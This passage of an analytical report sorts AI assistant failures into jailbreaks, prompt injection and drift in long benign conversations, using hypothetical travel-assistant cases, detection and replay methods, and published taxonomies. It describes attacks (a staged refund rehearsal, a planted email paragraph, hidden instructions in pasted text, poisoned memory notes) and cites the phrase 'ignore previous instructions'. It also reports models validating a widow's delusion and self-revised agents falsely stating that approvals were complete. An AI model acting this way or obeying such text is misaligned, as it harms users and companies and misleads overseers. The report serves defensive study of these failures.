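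The change was present at the first checkpoint in each session and did not grow afterwards. A detector that looked for a trend within the session would therefore miss it, even though the answers differed from those the model would give in a fresh conversation. Material from unrelated sessions had much the same effect, so the cause seems to be the kind of material in the context rather than the history of a particular exchange. On a scale from 0 to 3, answers moved away from the usual assistant manner by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and almost nothing for GPT-6. These figures measure change rather than rule-breaking, since having a favourite programming language, for example, is harmless.

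In the widow's case, the result would depend on how much of her conversation the comparison copy received.

| What the comparison copy receives | What a difference in the answers would reflect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her latest message only | Everything earlier in the conversation | The message may make no sense alone |
| A neutral note of the facts and her latest message | The history apart from those facts | A slip in the note changes the answer |
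| All her messages but none of the replies | The assistant's own earlier replies | Her messages already contain the belief |
| The whole conversation, given to another model | Differences between the two models | The other model may drift too |

Şenol used the third comparison on 48 maths problems, with the information spread over several turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when its earlier replies were left out of the context and 69% when they were kept. *Drift No More?* (2025) used the fourth comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the reference for a small Llama model.

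The travel company could run any of these tests with only ordinary access to a model. The tests take extra computing, and the company would need to sample each answer more than once because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. It could save money by testing only conversations whose cumulative sum had begun to rise.

A difference between the answers does not prove that anything is wrong. The method would also miss a constantly sycophantic chatbot like the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, because its fresh answer would be just as bad. The method also needs judges to score the answers, and judges disagree. When Ding and colleagues had models from five families score the same answers, the average change ranged from 0.17 points away from the usual assistant manner to 0.12 points towards it.

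### Monitoring and limiting the persona

A developer with access to a model's activations could monitor the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates its usual persona from other characters. Lu and colleagues suggest using that position as a real-time warning that the model is drifting. The monitoring would add little computation and would not require anyone to read the conversation.

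But in their experiments, therapy-like conversations moved models away from the usual persona on average, so a monitor would probably flag many harmless conversations about grief. A normal reading might not mean normal behaviour either. Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-32B back towards the assistant end of the axis after a long session. The reading recovered but the answers did not, and the answers' scores fell slightly as the push grew stronger. The test covered only one layer (a stage of the computation) of one model.

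The same measurement can be used to intervene. In *activation capping*, software checks the model's position on the axis as it writes and moves it back if it has gone too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

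Lu and colleagues applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ close to the average position of each model's ordinary assistant replies. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That figure comes from persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. For conversations that drifted, the evidence is a handful of replays in which the capped model stopped encouraging a user's delusion or isolation. The researchers had also checked their chosen settings against these examples. The replays show that capping can help in these conversations, but not how often it would. The replays also reused the user's original messages, although a user who got a more cautious reply might have written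 something different next.

### Carrying warnings into later conversations

The widow always returned to the same conversation. If she had started a new one each evening, no single transcript would have shown how her belief grew. OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* in May 2026 to address risks spread over several conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them later if they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create the notes and how long ChatGPT should consider them.

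OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a conversation and tested the changes on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations.

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | Safe replies improved by 50% | Safe replies improved by 16% |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe replies improved by 39% | Safe replies improved by 52% |

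A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so these percentages do not show how many unsafe replies remain. In over 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in a later conversation. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

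The tests were internal, and the work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A belief that airline staff are sending messages through departure gates would not be covered unless the widow also seemed to be in danger or a danger to someone else.

### Why clinicians want to follow the whole conversation

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and four colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests measure the wrong thing. The tests grade the last reply in a scripted dialogue of one or a few turns, while clinicians describe patients whose beliefs hardened over days or weeks. The paper compares this to offering help with alcohol only to people who are already jaundiced. Some of the harm, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends, may occur without the chatbot writing anything openly unsafe.

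He therefore wants tests to report, turn by turn, when the model first validates a doubtful belief, whether it answers contradictions, and how long it keeps trying to help. One existing test does this over 12 turns, with separate scores for confirming delusions, enabling harm and offering help. A test of only the last reply would rate two chatbots equally if both gave the widow the same cautious answer at turn 200, even if one had questioned her belief since turn 40 and the other had encouraged it until the previous evening. In one such test, published by OpenAI, the share of acceptable replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was steadier.

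Morrin does not think transcripts are enough, however closely a monitor reads them. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. He proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue. With their consent, researchers could then link transcripts to later sleep, behaviour and medical records. This would give detectors something better to predict than another model's assessment of the text. Collecting the data would be slow, however, and the people who agreed to take part might differ from those who came to harm.

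### Acting on an alarm

Wrongly flagging a jailbreak may leave a user without one answer, whereas a false alarm about the widow could mean telling a grieving woman that she seems unwell when she only wanted to talk about her husband. Ending the conversation is not obviously safer. Morrin likens an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the subject becomes difficult. Studies of psychotherapy link early termination to worse outcomes, though this does not prove that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect. Frequent warnings could also seem intrusive and drive people away.

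A less intrusive response is to correct the model without interrupting the user. The experiments by Leins and colleagues suggest that monitoring can help with this, mainly by showing what to correct. Reminders triggered by measured drift were no less frequent than reminders on a fixed schedule and worked no better overall, possibly because the model had to drift some way before the trigger fired. The most effective reminder named the behaviour that had faded. For the travel assistant, that would be an instruction to stop treating gate changes as messages, which the monitoring team could write only if it knew what the assistant had been saying.

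In 2023, after a *New York Times* journalist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the company acknowledged that long conversations were more likely to go wrong and temporarily limited their length. This cruder remedy requires no detector and no monitoring of messages, but it would also cut off a programmer after 300 turns of useful work.

### Privacy

To follow the gate conversation, a monitor has to process weeks of messages about a woman's dead husband, though she first contacted the travel company about a suitcase. She probably does not expect the company's staff to read them. If the company deletes old messages to protect her privacy, it may lose the turns that show how the assistant's replies changed.

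Akpinar and colleagues try to reduce the intrusion by analysing only the model's replies. This protects users only partly, because a reply can reveal what the user said, as when it offers condolences. The researchers also recommend encrypting the results, keeping them no longer than necessary, and testing detectors on artificial or previously collected conversations rather than having staff routinely read customers' chats.

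A cumulative sum has the advantage that updating it requires only the previous total and the latest score, so software could score each reply as it appears and store one number instead of the conversation. However, nobody could then check whether an alarm was justified without asking the user for the text. Safety summaries keep more information but concentrate on the most sensitive parts of the conversation.

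Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using their flags to judge particular users or conversations, which is sensible because one flag is weak evidence. A monitoring team could use the flags to compare two versions of the assistant, but it would need other evidence before deciding that the widow was at risk.

### Testing without an agreed answer

In a jailbreak test, researchers can check whether the model supplied the forbidden information. They have no equivalent check for whether the assistant should have become less warm at turn 80 or challenged the widow at turn 120, and experts could reasonably disagree. Most studies therefore use language models as judges. In their small pilot, Liu and colleagues removed the safety prompts from the transcripts so that the judges would not know which conversations had received them. A simple classifier still identified which of three versions a transcript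 came from 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the differences in style that it detected may also have influenced the judges.

Language models also play the users in many of these tests. A newer model may detect the test if the user seems artificial or declines into delusion too neatly, and reply more carefully than it would to a customer. A team that set its alarm thresholds using those replies would misjudge the ordinary level of risk. Real transcripts avoid this problem, but the earlier replies in them often come from a different or older model, so replaying one tests how the new model continues a conversation it would not have had.

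## Whether the three belong in separate categories

Security organisations would agree that the passport transcript, in which a planted email takes control of an assistant, shows an indirect prompt injection. Some would call the refund transcript a jailbreak, some a prompt injection, and some both. The main published classifications cover only attacks, so the gate transcript fits none of their categories.

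### Published classifications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. An earlier version of its entry on prompt injection, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, in which a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. The 2025 list still classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to the company Pillar Security.

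Pillar Security reports that *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US research organisation MITRE, also treats jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, but the wording of the entries does not support this. *LLM Jailbreak* is a separate entry that covers any way of getting a model to override its safety behaviour. This includes changing the model's parameters, which needs no prompt and so cannot be a kind of prompt injection. The two entries still overlap. According to *LLM Prompt Injection*, an attacker may use direct injection to obtain harmful content, while *LLM Jailbreak* lists telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, which is the classic form of prompt injection.

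The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks first by who the attacker is and what the attacker controls. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls any attack the main user makes through prompts a *direct prompting attack*. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. A direct prompt injection adds the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. One attack can be both. If the attacker instead controls a document or web page that the model will read, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The terms are not quite settled even within the taxonomy, because its index lists direct prompting attacks under "Prompt Injection".

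Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking in a March 2024 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). His test for injection was whether an application joins trusted text to untrusted text, and he defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. He thought injection was much more serious, because a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, while an injected assistant could leak its user's email. That ranking has dated, since by June 2026 the US government was restricting two models over a reported jailbreak.

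His practical argument has lasted better. A company might buy a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. The detector could block a user who hides a request for a dangerous recipe in a sentimental story, yet let through an email that plainly asks for the latest sales figures. The email is an attack only because of who sent it and what the assistant can do, since nothing in its text is forbidden.

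Willison also conceded "a lot of overlap" between jailbreaking and prompt injection. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its rules for generating images, so a user can sometimes jailbreak these products through prompt injection.

### Why Schulhoff changed his mind

Sander Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models, used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. To him, injection meant tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking meant tricking a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service. When he wrote the competition's research paper, he found no agreed definitions and relied on what he took to be the consensus.

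Schulhoff corrected himself in February 2024, a month before Willison's post. He explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that a conversation on X changed his mind. Learn Prompting's expanded version, *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), describes the conversation. Riley Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, another user questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison and Greshake explained the difference.

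Schulhoff now holds that prompt injection and jailbreaking exploit different weaknesses. Injection overrides a developer's instructions and works because models cannot distinguish those instructions from a user's input, which he considers a design flaw. Jailbreaking bypasses a model's safety mechanisms and can also exploit gaps in training. If he is right, better safety training alone would not stop injection.

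His own example shows how hard they are to separate. A website recommends books based on a description of a reader, but a visitor instead enters an instruction to ignore everything else and threaten the president. This overrides the website's instructions and also asks for something that the model's safety training should prevent. He adds that jailbreaking involves no developer instructions, which, taken literally, would mean that nobody could jailbreak a product that has a system prompt.

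| Classification | Jailbreaking and prompt injection | The refund transcript |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, earlier wording | Jailbreaking is another name for direct injection | Both |
| MITRE | Separate entries that overlap | Fits either |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Overlapping kinds of direct prompting attack | Direct injection, arguably also a jailbreak |
| Willison | Separate, with some overlap | Injection |
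| Schulhoff | Separate | Injection |

PromptRiskDB's *Jailbreak in LLM Malicious Use* quotes a classification with the opposite nesting, in which prompt injection is one of four groups of jailbreak methods.

Willison and Schulhoff would call the refund an injection because the fare rule was the travel company's and sat in the system prompt. This report defines a jailbreak by who broke the rule rather than who wrote it. The customer probably did not know whether the company or OpenAI was responsible for the first refusal. If OpenAI had trained the same rule into the model, his messages and the company's loss would have been the same, so it would be odd for the label to change. But the label then doesn't show whether the rule was in the system prompt or trained into the model, which matters because the company can quickly rewrite its system prompt but cannot retrain the model.

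### What researchers count

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi et al., 2026) used a language model to collect the attacks named in 932 research papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. It counted 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712 papers and 472 of prompt injection in 192. These counts measure what researchers write about, not which attack is more common or more dangerous. They also do not show that the two attacks differ in kind, because the team chose the categories beforehand. The team defined jailbreaking by what the attack gets past (safety training) and prompt injection by how it arrives (through outside data), so an attack could meet both definitions.

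The team's second classification is better evidence. It sorts 507 types of attack by the attacker's goal and by the defence the attack bypasses. Of the 49 types that use indirect injection, 45 are meant to take over a system or its tools, and none is meant to bypass safety training. Of the 315 that rely on disguise, persuasion or non-text input, 286 are meant to bypass safety training. In published research, then, the two groups mostly have different goals.

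However, these are types of attack rather than individual attacks, and the researchers added 106 types that no paper in the collection mentions. The results also depend on the sorting rules. The passport theft used planted text to steal information. Iyer and colleagues place no types in that combination, although they list two public tests that cover it. They may have counted such thefts as takeovers because the assistant has to act.

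In their audit of tests, HarmBench, a widely used test of jailbreaks, has no combination of aim and technique in common with AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test injection. A good score on HarmBench is therefore no evidence about whether a developer's model will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### The argument for a single category

Someone could reply that all these schemes divide up one problem:

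1. Everything a model reads reaches it as a single stream of text.
2. Models do not reliably track who wrote which part of the stream.
3. So whenever text leads a model outside its rules, the failure is the same.

The claim about a single stream is true of current language models. As Willison pointed out in 2023, any difference between an instruction and a piece of data ends up as a list of numbers in these models.

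The claim about tracking is well supported, at least for the models Ye and colleagues examined in their work on role confusion. Their attack with imitated reasoning also connects jailbreaks with injections, because it worked both in chat and against agents. In chat, absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the attack does not seem to have depended on a plausible argument.

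But the conclusion follows only if a mistake about the source causes the failure every time. Ye and colleagues do not claim this. They note that jailbreaking in chat is broader than prompt injection, and they study only jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role.

Always knowing who had written each word would reliably help a model with only one of the three, prompt injection. The model would have recognised the paragraph about passports as a stranger's and probably left it alone. It might still have paid the refund, because the assistant never mistook the customer for the employer. The staged rehearsal changed what the customer seemed to be asking for. The model might also still have agreed with the widow, since nobody had disguised who was speaking.

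All three failures come from a model's tendency to go along with its context, so a defender of the single category could concede the point about sources and still group them together. Willison has called language models gullible, and added that they need to stay that way because they are useful only if they follow instructions. But the same tendency also produced the good summary of the customer's emails, so it cannot by itself explain what went wrong.

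### What a shared mechanism leaves open

Even if one mechanism lay behind all three cases, the travel company would still have to decide whom to contact and what to change.

| | Refund | Passport | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | The company | The customer and her companion | The widow |
| Who set out to cause it | The customer | A stranger | Nobody |
| What the company could have changed | A refund tool that checks the fare | Approval for messages to new recipients | A correction to the assistant's replies well before turn 200 |
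| What closing the customer's account would do | Stop him until he opens another | Punish the victim | Cut off a grieving woman |

The last row gives the clearest reason to keep the cases separate. The same response is sensible in the first column, unjust in the second and possibly cruel in the third. If a team recorded all three as "model manipulated by its context", the description would be accurate but wouldn't help the team decide what to do next.

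A single category is more useful to people who build models. Wallace and colleagues found that training a model to rank its instructions also made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Some fixes to an application also work against both jailbreaks and injections. For example, a refund tool that checks the fare will refuse an ineligible refund whether the request comes from a customer's story or a planted email. Researchers looking for causes therefore have good reason to study jailbreaks and injections together, although a monitoring team has to separate them before it acts.

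### Drift as a reliability fault

One objection to a third category is that drift is a reliability fault, not a security matter. Security classifications are built around an adversary. Each of the 16 tactics in MITRE's catalogue describes something "the adversary" is doing, such as gaining access or stealing data. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures that occur without adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. On this view, the assistant's reply to the widow is the same kind of fault as a wrong departure time, and the people who fix bugs should deal with it.

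The lack of an attacker isn't enough to exclude benign persistent conversation, because prompt injection doesn't always have one either. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that someone had built to answer questions from the documentation of his software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The chatbot had searched the documentation for something relevant and found release notes containing a sample instruction to pretend to be a gerbil, which nobody had planted as an attack. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection. A security team would want to know about it, since a hostile instruction could have come in the same way.

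Inaccuracy is also a poor comparison, because a wrong departure time is a simple mistake, whereas the reply to the widow went against policy. A more capable assistant would get the time right, but it might only have encouraged the widow more persuasively.

Drift also matters for security. Lu and colleagues found that artificially pushing models away from their usual assistant persona made them more likely to take on other identities, which affected how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. A model that has drifted the same way during an innocent conversation may therefore be easier to attack, though the experiment did not test this.

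Much of the objection is right about method. An attack success rate means little when nobody is attacking, and a company can learn little from a bounty for finding failures about how often they arise by themselves. The widow will not study a new safeguard to find a way round it, so a modest correction might be enough for her even if a determined attacker would soon defeat it. Medicine and product safety have more experience with this kind of harm than computer security does. MITRE and NIST can reasonably leave drift out of a catalogue of attacks, as long as nobody mistakes the catalogue for a full list of the ways an assistant can go wrong.

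The name of the third category is also somewhat misleading. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are failures by definition, but a benign persistent conversation is only a situation, and most such conversations presumably break no rule. The category should cover only the off-policy behaviour that develops in these conversations, not every failure without an attacker. After a 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered its users even without a long conversation, and an assistant asked to tidy a desktop may delete every file in its first turn.

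### The same words with a different motive

A harder objection is that every multi-turn jailbreak works through drift, so a jailbreak and a benign conversation differ only in the user's intent. MITRE lists gradual escalation from harmless prompts among its jailbreak strategies, which fairly describes the widow's conversation apart from the motive. The Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues measured gives the same kind of reading whether a model has left its usual persona because of a single jailbreak, a slow escalation or a conversation that went wrong by itself. Activation capping helped with both jailbreaks and drift.

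This is partly right. A model has access only to the text, not to the motive behind it. If an attacker had typed the widow's exact messages and received the same replies, the model would have failed in the same way.

But not every attack that uses several messages depends on drift. The multi-turn method that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested usually worked on one small model even without the conversation history, so drift cannot explain those successes. An attacker who splits a task among several conversations may not need drift either, because each answer could be what the model would have given in a fresh conversation.

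Users with different intentions also tend to behave differently. A user who wants a forbidden answer is likely to change their story after a refusal and stop once they get the answer. The widow wasn't after a forbidden answer, so if the assistant had gently disagreed with her at turn 120, she might have argued or gone quiet, but she would have had no reason to disguise her question. Individual transcripts from the two groups can look the same, but the groups still behave differently overall. They differ most after the company changes something, because only one group is trying to get around the change.

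The rest of the objection concerns the model more than the monitoring team. The assistant should not tell anyone that airline staff are sending messages through departure gates, whether the user is bereaved, curious or testing its limits. A developer does not need to know which of these applies to train the assistant not to say it.

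## How to classify a doubtful case

A monitoring team needs to know what caused a failure before it closes an account, warns a customer or changes a tool. It can often find out by asking four questions about the transcript and running two experiments on it.

### Four questions

The reviewer starts by checking that the behaviour really was off-policy under the rules in force that day, because a plain mistake needs a different repair. The reviewer then asks:

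1. Who wrote the text that changed the model's behaviour?
2. Did the writer have the authority to give the model that instruction?
3. Did anyone seek a result that they knew or suspected the rules forbade?
4. Did the change come from one message or from many?

| What the reviewer finds | Label |
|---|---|
| The model followed text from a source without authority as if it were an instruction | Prompt injection, even if nobody meant harm |
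| The user sought the forbidden result and got it | Jailbreak, or multi-turn jailbreak if it took several messages |
| Nobody sought the result, and the model's behaviour changed over a long exchange | Drift in a benign persistent conversation |
| None of these | Other, with a description |
| The evidence fits more than one answer | Unresolved, with the candidates listed |

A case can have two labels. A customer who plants an instruction on his own web page for the assistant to read has used a prompt injection to carry out a jailbreak.

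Without an "unresolved" label, a reviewer has to choose one of the three causes even when the evidence doesn't settle which one is right. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents after they fail. The system labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it cannot isolate the cause.

Finding the text that changed the behaviour is often the hardest part. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The call to the refund tool only carries out a decision the agent has already made, even though it looks like the failure. On a benchmark the paper cites, language models that tried to identify the responsible step from the record of a failed run were right at most about 14% of the time.

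People may not be much better. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that two reviewers can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. It also cites a study in which always blaming the last step matched the accepted answer 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. On failures whose cause could be confirmed by rerunning the agent, the same rule did little better than chance.

### Removing the suspected text

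In the *removal test*, the team replaces the suspected text in the conversation with something neutral and lets the model continue from there. The test needs simulated tools, because rerunning the refund transcript with real ones could pay out another €640.

The team should keep the wording of the rest of the conversation unchanged. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks and found that models often treat an ambiguous request differently after a small change of wording. A reviewer who tidies up the rest of the conversation may therefore be measuring the effect of those edits.

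A single rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same text in different ways. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The team therefore has to rerun the unedited conversation as well and compare the two:

effect = share of unedited runs that go off-policy − share of edited runs that go off-policy.

Suppose the assistant sends the passport numbers in 18 of 30 reruns with the hotel's paragraph and in none of 30 without it. The paragraph's effect is 60 percentage points. If the team had run the test only once, without the paragraph, and the assistant had not sent the numbers, that would have been little evidence that the paragraph was the cause, because the assistant also withholds them in 12 of the 30 runs with the paragraph.

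Canale and Soulis call the unedited rerun a placebo. They used it to score how well 13 models could diagnose the failures of other agents. Each model chose one action to replace, and the agent continued from that point five times. The researchers subtracted the success rate of five continuations that kept the original action. The highest-scoring model raised the success rate by 51 points, but 5 of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model. A team could reasonably ask a model to identify the suspected text, as long as the team tests the model's choice.

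*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used the same logic to explain odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading terms in the code. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by 15 or less.

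Those thresholds suit small samples. With 30 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference can be as large as 1.96 × √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 25 points, so a drop of 20 points could easily be luck. An investigation of 5 to 15 such edits cost the researchers $1 to $2, which is little compared with the harm of wrongly closing an account.

Reading a model's activations may not replace running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading activations and asked it to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than when it had only the transcript.

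If removing the text stops the off-policy behaviour, the text helped to cause it. This does not show who wrote the text or why, or that the text was enough by itself. A failure may need two causes together, in which case removing either one stops it and each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the credit by averaging each step's effect over every combination of the other steps, which gives two causes that are both needed half each. If either of two texts would have been enough, removing only one changes nothing, so a team that tests them separately will wrongly rule out both. The team should also try removing them together.

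Unexpected behaviour in a long conversation often seems to have several causes. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece and the model did worse than when it received the same information in a single request. They replaced one earlier model reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's remaining messages. In 64% of the conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result, and two-thirds of those conversations had several such replies. A reply's distance from the end made almost no difference, so a reviewer should check earlier turns as well as the last few.

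The same study repeated 60 of the most influential edits, and only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Like the replays that tested activation capping, these runs reused the user's recorded messages.

### Starting again in a fresh conversation

The *fresh-conversation test* reuses the drift comparison to explain a known failure. The team sends only the last request to a new copy of the assistant with the same system prompt and tools.

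If the assistant fails again without the earlier conversation, the cause is in the last request, in material the assistant fetched, or in the model or application itself. If the assistant behaves well, something in the earlier conversation mattered, but this result does not distinguish an attacker's careful preparation from a long, benign conversation.

The team must also start the new conversation with an empty memory, because some assistants save notes about a user and load them at the start of every session. It then has to decide whether to include outside material. If it attaches the same mailbox, the passport customer's request for a summary would bring back the hotel's email and might cause a second leak. A second leak would rule out the earlier conversation as a necessary cause.

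### The procedure applied to the travel assistant

These are the results one would expect from the three transcripts.

| | Refund | Passport | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected text | The request to rehearse a refund call | A paragraph in the hotel's email | The assistant's own replies from turn 120 |
| Who wrote it | The customer | A stranger | The assistant |
| Authority | Enough to start a rehearsal, not to waive the fare rule | None | None |
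| Who sought the forbidden result | Probably the customer | Perhaps the stranger, but not the customer | Nobody |
| One message or many | Several | One email | Many |
| With the text removed | Probably no refund | Probably no leak | Probably less agreement about the gates |
| In a fresh conversation | Probably no refund | A leak, if the mailbox is the same | Probably no agreement |
| Label | Multi-turn jailbreak | Prompt injection | Drift |

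The passport case is the easiest. The removal test would identify a paragraph that the customer neither wrote nor asked the assistant to obey. The team can choose the label without knowing whether a thief or a careless hotel sent the email, though it would need to know before calling the police.

The experiments cannot distinguish the refund case from the gates case. In both, the failure should disappear in a fresh conversation and become less likely when part of the history is removed. The labels differ because the refund customer seems to have wanted something he knew he could not have. He proposed the rehearsal only after asking for his money and learning that the fare did not allow a refund. A real trainer might have done the same out of curiosity but would presumably have told the company about the €640 when it arrived, so what the customer did with the money is better evidence of his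 intent than anything he typed.

The gate transcript is also harder to test than the refund, because the widow's own messages express her belief. If the team removed all the assistant's replies and it still agreed with her, they should suspect ordinary sycophancy as well as drift, and changing the conversation's history would not fully fix the problem.

### Identical messages, different motives

Suppose two customers have the same conversation with the travel assistant, word for word. Each asks how staff check a caller's identity and gradually moves on to which details would be enough to change another passenger's booking. The company's rules forbid the assistant to disclose this, but it does at turn 20. One customer has just been locked out of her own booking and wonders how the system works, while the other wants to take a stranger's ticket.

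Only the attacker has carried out a multi-turn jailbreak, because the curious customer never suspected that she was asking for anything forbidden. Both replay tests would give the same results for the two conversations.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs everyday questions with both harmless and malicious purposes. For instance, someone who asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone may want to save a relative's family photos or expose another person's private conversations.

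The team has to look outside the conversation to tell the two customers apart. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors that cover a single turn, a whole session or several linked sessions. A reviewer should record which was available, because "no sign of intent" is much weaker evidence after reading one message than after a month of linked sessions. In Salmani and Lewis's experiments, the simulated attackers' messages generally looked safer as the conversation went on, although the attackers' aim had not changed, so it would be a mistake to rely on how harmless the last few messages look.

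If the assistant had refused at turn 12 and the curious customer had invented a job in airline security to get past the refusal, she would have been attempting a jailbreak from then on, even if she was still only curious. The label depends on what she knew about the rule, and that can change partway through a conversation. Whichever label applies, the company should stop the assistant from giving these details to anyone.

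### Text the user did not write

A customer copies a packing list from a travel forum and pastes it into the chat. The list has an instruction near the bottom, in text too small for her to notice, to send her itinerary to an outside address. The assistant follows it. The instruction appears in the log as part of her message.

This is still prompt injection, because a stranger wrote the instruction and she did not know it was there. The removal test can show that the hidden line caused the leak. If the same line appears in other customers' messages or on the forum, she probably didn't write it.

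Suppose another customer finds a prompt advertised online as a way to make any travel assistant ignore its fare rules, pastes it in, and it works. A stranger wrote this text as well, but this is a jailbreak because the customer chose the text for its effect. A customer who pastes in a prompt because a friend said it would make the assistant "more helpful" falls between these two cases. It is a jailbreak if she suspected what kind of help the prompt would unlock.

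### Role-play that outlasts its purpose

A nervous traveller asks the assistant to play a strict border officer so he can practise answering questions. The assistant plays the part well. Forty turns later, he mentions that his real passport expires in five months and asks whether he can still travel. The assistant, still in character, tells him it has cancelled his entry permit and he must surrender his passport.

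The best label for this case is drift in a benign conversation. Nobody was trying to get that answer, and the instruction to play an officer came from someone entitled to give it. The assistant broke a rule about giving accurate travel advice, which the game had not suspended. To test the label, the team can add a line just before the question saying that the practice is over. If the assistant then answers normally, it had carried the role too far. If it still talks about confiscating passports, the longer history probably influenced it more than the role did.

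The reviewer should compare the purpose of the role-play with what the user was asking for when it went wrong. Hard questions from an imaginary officer help a traveller practise, but a real payment does not help anyone rehearse a refund call. The traveller's role-play would have become a jailbreak if the traveller had noticed that the officer would reveal things the assistant normally withheld, and had kept the game going to get them.

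### Breaking a rule for a harmless reason

The travel company's system prompt might also forbid the assistant to mention rival airlines. A customer stranded at midnight asks for other flights home, and the assistant refuses. She then asks for a short story about a traveller who finds a way home that night, and the story includes a rival's real departure time.

A user who gets a forbidden weather forecast by asking for it in a bedtime story has jailbroken the model, even if she has an excellent reason. Her reason affects how serious the case is, but not what kind of case it is. A team that drops the label whenever it sympathises with the user will lose track of which tricks work, and a dishonest customer might use the same story to get something more valuable.

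A sensible company would not punish the customer, but it might reconsider its rule, since the refusal left her stranded. If she had simply asked for "any flight tonight" without first being refused, she would not have known about the rule, and the assistant alone would be at fault for naming the rival. The case would fit none of the three categories, because nobody tried to get round the rule and the conversation was short.

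### Instructions saved for later

An assistant that saves notes can fail because of text written weeks earlier. The reviewer has to trace the note to the session it came from and ask the four questions about that session. If the hotel's email had caused the assistant to save an instruction to copy the hotel on every future booking, the later leaks would be prompt injection. If a customer had persuaded the assistant to record that he had a manager's approval for refunds, the later refunds would be jailbreaks.

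A note that the assistant wrote for its own use is harder to label. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks and let them revise their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. They then stopped the revisions, gave each agent new tasks, and compared it with a copy that had never revised anything, with no attack on either.

| | Agents that had revised themselves | Unrevised copies |
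|---|---|---|
| Safety failures in the 720 selected tests | 316 (44%) | 0 |
| Safety failures in all 3,435 candidate tests | 1,105 (32%) | 833 (24%) |
| Tasks completed in the selected tests | 47% | 36% |

The contrast between 316 and 0 exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the unrevised copy passed and the revised agent failed. The eight-point gap across all candidates is a fairer measure, though the same search influenced those tests. Revising also made the agents more useful, so a developer would want to allow it.

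In one case, an agent had written itself a rule to assume the usual limits of authority wherever a task needed approval. When the user later asked it to tell a supplier that a record was still pending, it drafted a document saying that the internal approvals were complete. Some other tests put more pressure on the agent. In one, the user asked it to include banking details in a casual dinner message, so the request itself, as well as the saved rule, encouraged disclosure.

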